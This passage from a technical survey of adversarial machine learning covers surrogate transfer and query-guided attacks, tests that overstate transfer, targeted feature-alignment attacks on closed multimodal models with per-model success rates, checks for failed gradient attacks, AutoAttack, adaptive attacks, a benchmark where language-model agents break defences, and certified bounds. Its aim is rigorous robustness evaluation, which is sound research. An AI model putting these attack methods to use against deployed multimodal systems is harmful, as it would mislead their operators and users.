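They then submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service with its own set of labels. Of the 100 examples optimised on four surrogates, 76% got labels unrelated to the picture, but only 18% got labels close to the target class. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers decided themselves which labels counted as unrelated or close, so the figures are approximate, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the difference between 18% and 2%.

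### Combining a surrogate with queries

If the attacked model returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. They try q small random moves u₁, …, u_q, each of length σ, and weight each direction by the resulting change in the loss:

estimate = (1/q) Σᵢ [(J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x)) / σ] · uᵢ

This works with any model that returns scores, but a few random directions cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, therefore tilt the directions towards the surrogate's gradient:

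uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, rᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to v, and λ sets how much the attacker relies on the surrogate. The best λ depends on α, the cosine of the angle between v and the attacked model's gradient. The attacker can estimate α with a few queries, because a short step along v shows how quickly the loss changes in that direction, and a few random steps give an estimate of the gradient's length.

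Cheng and colleagues derive exact limits for α. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 50 queries per step, they are as follows:

| Cosine α | Best source of the gradient |
|---|---|
| below 0.0026 | queries alone, in directions perpendicular to v |
| 0.0026 to 0.026 | queries tilted towards v |
| above 0.026 | the surrogate alone, without these queries |

The cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured are therefore small but useful. If the attacker had to choose between the surrogate alone and untilted queries alone, then by the same theory the queries would work better below a cosine of about 0.018 with 50 queries per step, or about 0.08 with 1,000.

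Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack.

| Attacked model | Queries alone | Queries guided by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 |

Success rates were at least 97% in every case and nearly the same for both methods. The reduction in queries was largest for ResNet-50, the model most similar to the surrogate. The surrogate's gradient became less useful as the attack went on, so λ had to fall during the run. Keeping λ at 0.5 could even increase the number of queries. When the random directions were also restricted to coarse patterns, the attack on Inception-v3 needed an average of 910 queries without the surrogate and 1,047 with λ fixed at 0.5.

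With many surrogates, the attacker can use the queries to choose the weights of the ensemble. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) does this with 20 surrogates, so the search covers 20 weights instead of many thousands of colour values. Successful targeted attacks on several image classifiers needed about three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than with existing methods. The perturbations are computed on the surrogates, so the method depends on the attacked model resembling some mixture of them.

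### How tests of transfer mislead

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which has led to unfair comparisons. Some common practices make transfer look better than it is, such as including the surrogates themselves in the average success rate. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average above 98.6% for its ensemble attack, but four of the seven models averaged were surrogates. For an older attack in the same comparison, the average was 94.8% over all seven models and 89.3% over the three that were not surrogates.

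With a large budget, an attack can also succeed just by damaging the image, which can look like transfer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise with an average change of about 24 levels made the five networks misclassify 14% to 33% of the images they had originally classified correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore recommends untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test and targeted attacks at 16/255 as a second test. At 4/255, most targeted attacks had a success rate of nearly 0%. The paper also counts only inputs that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

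A defence that looks safe when tested only against ordinary surrogates may be much weaker against an attacker who picks a better one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared attackers who could choose a defended surrogate with attackers who could not. The choice increased the expected loss of accuracy from about 4.6 to 17.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (a factor of 3.73) and from about 3.7 to 7.9 on ImageNet (a factor of 2.15).

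### Closed multimodal models

Commercial models that answer questions about images now receive much of the attention. An attacker usually doesn't know their architecture, and the output is free text instead of one label from a fixed list. Most attacks therefore try to give the image the same internal features as another image that the attacker has chosen. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) writes the problem as

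minimise over x′: Σⱼ Wⱼ · Lⱼ(fⱼ(x′), fⱼ(z)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where z is the chosen image, fⱼ is a public vision encoder such as a version of CLIP, Lⱼ measures the difference between the two sets of features, and the weights Wⱼ change during the run. This is the general algorithm with a new loss and an ensemble as the surrogate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) follows the same pattern. It matches features of the whole image and of its parts, and gives as its reason for using several encoders that a single one has biases that don't transfer.

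*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compared earlier attacks of this kind on six closed models. It counted an attack as successful if its similarity score was at least 0.8 out of 1.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
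| M-Attack | 22.4% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| FOA | 24.8% | 3.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 39.5% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 11.1% | 21.5% | 23.5% |

These attacks were competitors of the paper's own method, so their developers might have achieved higher success rates with them. But the attacks rank in nearly the same order on every model, and targeted transfer to closed models, at which older attacks almost always failed, is now clearly possible.

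*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that transfer keeps improving as the ensemble grows, with success rates above 90% on GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 39.5% in the table, because success rates for free text depend heavily on what the evaluator counts as success. M-Attack-v2 had an average similarity of 0.65 on GPT-4o, so many of its failures would probably count as successes under a lower threshold. For untargeted attacks, Malik and colleagues instead have GPT-4 check whether the description correctly identifies the main object in the picture.

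Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack-v2 succeeded slightly more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6, but one-seventh as often on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-4o. The success rate of a transfer attack doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is more robust or its gradients are just less aligned with those of the public encoders.

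## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

Most claims that a model is robust are based on a strong attack that found no adversarial example for some share of the test inputs. To conclude that the model is robust on those inputs, we must also assume that the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. Papers rarely state this assumption.

An attack can fail even when the model is not robust. An attack that seems to have failed may have passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point, an error known as silent success. An attack's reputation may also rest on results from other models. For example, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy works well on most adversarially trained networks but left a distilled network at 99% robust accuracy.

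An input that survives an attack may be robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Suppose adversarial examples exist for 90 out of 100 inputs. An attack that succeeds on 95% of those 90 inputs gives a robust accuracy of 14.5%, and about two thirds of the surviving inputs are robust. An attack on the same model that succeeds on only half of the 90 gives a robust accuracy of 55%, and fewer than one in five of the survivors are robust. The evaluator sees only the robust accuracy, and can't work out how many adversarial examples the attack missed without already knowing where they are. However, some attacks fail in ways the evaluator can detect.

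### Six failures and how to detect them

Pintor and colleagues list six ways in which a gradient attack can fail and give a check for each. The first two failures come from the model and the loss, so they affect any gradient attack. The other four come from how the attacker sets up and runs the search.

| Failure | Line of the algorithm | What the check looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | model, step | the input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or logits instead of the softmax |
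| Stochastic gradients | model, step | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the input | average over the randomness or over nearby points |
| Implementation error | selection | the returned point fails, but an earlier one fools the model | return the best point |
| Non-converging attack | loop, step | at least 1% of the improvement came in the last ten steps | more steps or a different step size |
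| Non-adaptive attack | model | the example fools the surrogate but not the attacked model | include every part of the defence |
| Unreachable misclassification | step, through the loss | the attack fails even without a budget | change the loss |

Four of the checks have a yes-or-no answer, and two need a threshold. The check for stochastic gradients compares the loss L₀ at the input with the losses L₁, …, Lₛ at s random points close to it:

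V(x) = min( (1/s) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀| , 1 )

If L₀ is 0.50 and four nearby losses are 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.45, the relative differences are 20%, 10%, 40% and 10%. V is their average, 20%, which is above the limit. Pintor and colleagues use 100 points within a radius of 0.001. On nine models, V averaged 0.41 for k-winners-take-all, 1.00 for random input transformations and about 0.03 or less for the other seven, so any limit between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups. But they chose the limit using the same models they demonstrate the check on, and V for a new defence could fall between the two groups.

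V can also give a false alarm when the loss is smooth. Because V divides by L₀, it can be high for an input very close to a class boundary if the loss is the logit margin. V misses a distilled network, whose flat loss makes V exactly 0, but the zero-gradient check detects it.

The convergence check uses D, the share of the total improvement in the loss that came in the last k steps. Suppose the best losses so far in a short run are

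1.00, 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08

The total improvement is 0.92. Over the last two steps, the best loss fell from 0.20 to 0.08, an improvement of 0.12, so with k = 2

D = 0.12/0.92 ≈ 13%

This is far above the 1% limit, so the attacker should continue. If the next four values are 0.060, 0.055, 0.053 and 0.052, D falls to 0.003/0.948, or about 0.3%, and the run passes.

Passing the test shows only that the loss has stopped falling. The attack on the distilled network had a D of 0 because it never moved from its starting point. The attack that ignored JPEG compression had a D of 0.00002, but it had converged on the wrong model, one without the compression.

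### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues recommend going through the checks in this order:

1. Choose the attack, its settings and the test inputs.
2. Check for zero and unstable gradients on a small random sample, such as ten inputs. If even one input has the problem, fix it before continuing.
3. Run the attack on all the inputs.
4. Check for silent success, incomplete convergence and examples that fool only the surrogate. Apply the remedies and repeat the attack on the affected inputs.
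5. If these checks find nothing but the attack still fails, run it without a budget on a small sample. If it fails on any of those inputs, change the loss.

The gradient checks come first because they need no attack, and an attack that used useless gradients would be wasted. Noisy gradients also make the convergence check unreliable. Using a small sample saves computation but can miss a fault that affects few inputs. Ten inputs have an 89% chance of revealing a fault that affects 20% of the test set, but only a 40% chance if it affects 5%.

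A program can automatically apply some of the remedies, such as returning the best point found, but choosing a better loss or deciding how to include a detector still takes human judgement.

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. In one case, an attack that passed all the checks did give an accurate result. Ordinary PGD gave an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model a robust accuracy of 48% on 100 images, and the checks found no problem. Croce and Hein had measured 49.25% for what is probably the same model, using AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.

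### Six published models that failed the last check

Pintor and colleagues also applied the checks to Auto-PGD attacks, with either cross-entropy or DLR loss, on six defended models by Stutz, Carmon, Sehwag, Wu, Ding, Rebuffi and their colleagues. The table shows how often each attack failed without a perturbation budget, and the robust accuracy on 100 images at ε = 8/255.

| Model | Failures without a budget, out of 10 (cross-entropy, DLR) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (cross-entropy, DLR) |
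|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 10, 10 | 90%, 90% |
| Carmon | 4, 3 | 59%, 55% |
| Sehwag | 4, 4 | 62%, 57% |
| Wu | 4, 3 | 62%, 59% |
| Ding | 2, 2 | 47%, 49% |
| Rebuffi | 4, 5 | 64%, 65% |

Their conclusion that all six evaluations are unreliable goes too far. An adversarial example always exists when the perturbation size is unlimited, so an attack that fails in that setting must have missed one. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attack may fail because no adversarial example exists.

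The two searches also test different images. Auto-PGD's first step has size 2ε, so if ε is 1 or more, it sends nearly every colour value to 0 or 1. An attack that gets stuck among such extreme images may still work well close to the original, where the loss is more nearly linear. So some of the failures may be due to Auto-PGD's step rule rather than the models.

A better test is to run other attacks at the same budget. Croce and Hein did this in 2020 for two of the six models, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

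| Attack at 8/255 | Carmon | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 50.12% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 60.64% | 50.26% |
| AutoAttack | 59.53% | 41.44% |

The warning was justified for Ding's model, because Auto-PGD alone overstated its robustness by almost nine points. The error for Carmon's model was only one or two points, and the fixed-step attack that Doldo and colleagues ran in 2025 found no lower robustness. Yet Carmon's model had more failures without a budget than Ding's. Ten inputs are too few to rank the models, because four failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 12% to 74%.

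The result for Stutz's model is more worrying because both attacks failed on all ten images, even with no limit on how much they could change each image. The 90% robust accuracy therefore deserves little trust until someone finds an attack that at least succeeds without a limit.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for new defences, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

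- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, in one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss**, in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB**, a minimum-norm attack, also with nine target classes and 100 steps each.
- **Square**, a random search with 5,000 queries.

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. The table shows how much accuracy can differ between the four attacks.

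| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

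FAB did not fool k-winners-take-all on any additional images, while Square, which does not use the noisy gradients, did best. On Chan and colleagues' model, Square was the worst of the four. An evaluator who had to pick one attack in advance would do best with targeted DLR, which was at most 12 points behind the best attack on every model. Each of the other three was between 59 and 89 points behind on its worst model.

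Combining attacks also helps when two attacks are about equally strong, because they often succeed on different images. On Wang and Zhang's model, the four attacks together lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 points more than the best single attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

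AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues got stronger results by combining it with their SDM attack, so AutoAttack must have failed on some images that could be attacked successfully. Pintor and colleagues adapted PGD to noisy gradients and lowered the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 9%, about half of AutoAttack's figure, but they tested only 100 images and may have used a different trained copy of the model.

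These gaps follow from AutoAttack's fixed design. The standard version doesn't average gradients, so models with random components need a separate version that averages 20 gradients per step. That version leaves out FAB, because FAB's examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. None of the losses accounts for a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and Auto-PGD and FAB can't differentiate through a component like JPEG compression. Newer versions of AutoAttack warn the user about randomness and zero gradients, but the user has to decide what to do next.

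### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Few defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure.

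The original evaluations often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and his co-authors read each defence's paper and code, guessed why the evaluation might have failed, wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each attempt. Their successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

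Their most useful advice concerns the loss. It should be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects an input when its score exceeds a limit. The attacker needs a negative logit margin and a detector score below the limit. Adding the two quantities seems natural, but it can favour the wrong point:

| Point | Logit margin | Detector score minus limit | Sum | Larger of the two | Result |
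|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −5.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | rejected |
| Q | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | succeeds |

Suppose an adversarial input must both fool a classifier and evade a detector, and each condition has a loss that is negative only when the condition is met. Input Q meets both conditions, while input P fools the classifier but is caught by the detector. If P fools the classifier by a large enough margin, the sum of its losses is lower than Q's. An attack that minimises the sum would then choose P over Q even with a perfect optimiser, so more steps or restarts wouldn't help. Minimising the larger of the two losses ranks Q first, because that value is negative only if both conditions are met.

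An attacker can also evade a detector by choosing a real image from a different class and changing x until its features in some inner layer match those of the chosen image. The detector then receives features much like those of an ordinary image.

Many of the defence papers also claimed that their method worked better when combined with adversarial training, but in several cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples because the defence hides the gradients, the model never learns to resist them.

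### Automating the design

Tramèr and his co-authors conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Adaptive AutoAttack, a later attempt to automate them by Yao and colleagues, searches over combinations of attacks, settings and losses. According to Pintor and colleagues, it beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. Its search is limited to the components it includes, so it could still fail against a defence that requires a new kind of loss.

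Language models could in principle write that loss. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code of a defence and asked them to produce adversarial images that break it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 teaching exercises from a Google self-study course that Carlini co-wrote. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but only 46 of those papers had code that still ran after a few hours' work.

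| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on the real defences | 54% | 21% |

The exercises implement defences from the literature too, so the difficulty probably lay more in understanding messy code than in the mathematics of the attack. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, but giving the agent the relevant paper did not significantly improve its success rate, which fits this explanation.

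These results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They still show that agents could already design some attacks without human help. Carlini and colleagues add that a successful attack on the benchmark doesn't settle whether a defence works, because they may have used simplified versions of some defences or chosen poor settings for them.

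### A test case: training by reinforcement

Zou, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) that an image classifier becomes much harder to attack with PGD if it learns by trial and error. During training, the classifier picks a label and gets a reward if the label is right. Half the time it samples the label from its own predicted probabilities, and the other half it picks completely at random.

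The loss is −log p_y when the random label is right and zero otherwise, so this is in effect ordinary cross-entropy training that skips an example whenever the label is wrong. With ten classes, the chance of using an example is 0.05 + 0.5p_y, so training favours examples where the model already gives the correct label a high probability. These models also had 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary supervised ones.

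The table shows the robust accuracy of four versions of a small CIFAR-10 network. For each version, the transfer row gives the lowest accuracy on examples optimised on any of the other three.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the model itself | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 7.18% | 7.92% | 9.53% | 22.56% |
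| AutoAttack, lowest figure | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-trained model's apparent robustness is mostly gradient masking. Transferred examples lowered its accuracy to 7.92% at what appears to be the same budget, so its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one that uses a surrogate, but PGD did far worse, missing adversarial examples for almost half of the test images.

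The high robustness claimed for the model should also have raised doubts. PGD had an ℓ₂ budget of 7.0, fourteen times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD at an ℓ₂ budget of only 3.0 and succeeded on 99.99% of the images. A model without adversarial training is very unlikely to withstand a budget of 7.0 on over half of the images.

The attack path gives a clue to what went wrong. On the supervised model, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained model, the cosine fell to about −0.2, so successive gradients partly opposed each other. This is what happens when an attack keeps jumping back and forth over a minimum. Each step had an ℓ₂ length of 0.3, more than half the usual budget for a whole attack, so smaller steps might have helped. Auto-PGD uses the same cross-entropy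 loss but shrinks its steps, and under it the two models were almost equal, at 16.71% and 15.42%. (The budget for AutoAttack probably differed from PGD's, since it did less damage to the supervised model.)

Zou and colleagues ran PGD from CleverHans, one of the libraries in which Pintor's team found that PGD returned the last point on its path, even if an earlier point had fooled the model. If the version Zou's team used had this error, an attack whose path jumps back and forth would often find an adversarial example and then lose it. Zou's team should therefore check for this failure, called silent success, first.

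They offer a theorem to explain why smaller and less consistent gradients protect a model, but it only limits how far one particular PGD path can raise the loss or reduce the margin. It does not rule out adversarial examples off that path, which are just as dangerous. They acknowledge that the training hides adversarial examples without removing them, but still describe the effect as a form of robustness that complements adversarial training.

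PGD also overstates the robustness of the combination with adversarial training, by at least 26 points. But the combination leads the supervised, adversarially trained model by about 13 points under both transfer attacks and AutoAttack, which masking alone would not easily explain. The evidence for this lead is weaker than it looks, because the Square results may not be the separate test that Zou and colleagues treat them as. Their figures for FAB equal those for targeted Auto-PGD on all four models, which suggests that each column also counts the successes of the attacks before it.

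It is also unclear whether the model's lead comes from reinforcement learning, because the paper does not compare it with a supervised model trained for equally long. Nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack for the model either, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Reading robustness from the attack path

Inconsistent gradients alone don't show whether a model is robust or its gradients are masked. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step PGD paths on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. One network was trained normally and two were trained adversarially, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

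| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 on the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 on the model trained at 0.2. Yet the second model was slightly more robust at the smaller budget and far more robust at the larger one. Low agreement between gradients is therefore a reason to try a better attack, but it is a poor predictor of whether that attack will find more adversarial examples.

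Durgule also argues that the loss along the path is a poor guide, but the comparison behind this claim mixes two perturbation budgets. The two adversarially trained models had similar average losses at the last step, 0.39 and 0.44, in attacks at ε = 0.1, while their robust accuracy differed by 60 points at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the models are about equally robust, so one would expect their losses to be similar.

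The study's preferred measure is instead the number of steps before the model first makes an error, which can show whether a model fails at once or only late in the run. But the share of images that the model gets right at every step is the robust accuracy for that run, so it can't independently confirm that the model is robust. If the attack is too weak, both measures will make the model look robust.

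### What a certified bound proves

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A certified bound approaches it from below, with a proof that no perturbation in the feasible set changes the model's correct answer. If certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof, then

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy

The three-class example is simple enough to certify by hand. The original input is (0.50, 0.95), and with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and x₂ between 0.90 and 1.00. The lowest possible logit for A is 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 1.00 + 1 = 0.35. The logit for B is always 0.30, and the highest possible logit for C is 2 × 1.00 − 1.75 = 0.25. A therefore has the highest logit everywhere in the feasible set, and proving this required no search. At a budget of 0.10, the lowest logit for A is 0.20, which is below B's, so an adversarial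 example exists and the proof fails.

In a deep network, a proof can also fail when the model is robust. A simple proof method computes the range of each neuron's output from the ranges in the previous layer, but ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method only establishes that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, these overestimates can make the ranges too wide to prove robustness. If an attack and a proof both fail, we therefore still don't know whether the model is robust.

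A robustness certificate covers only the feasible set used in its proof. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues as a way to break certified defences. The attack makes natural-looking changes that exceed the certified budget, and the altered image then receives a certificate for the wrong class. The certificate is still mathematically correct, because small changes to the altered image would not change the wrong answer.

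When Croce and Hein compared defences in 2020, certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. On MNIST, however, a network trained for certification was the most robust model in their tests. At ε = 0.3, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and its certified accuracy was 93.32%. The difference is 64 of the 10,000 test images, on which AutoAttack failed but robustness was not proved. No attack within the budget can lower the model's accuracy on that test set below 93.32%.
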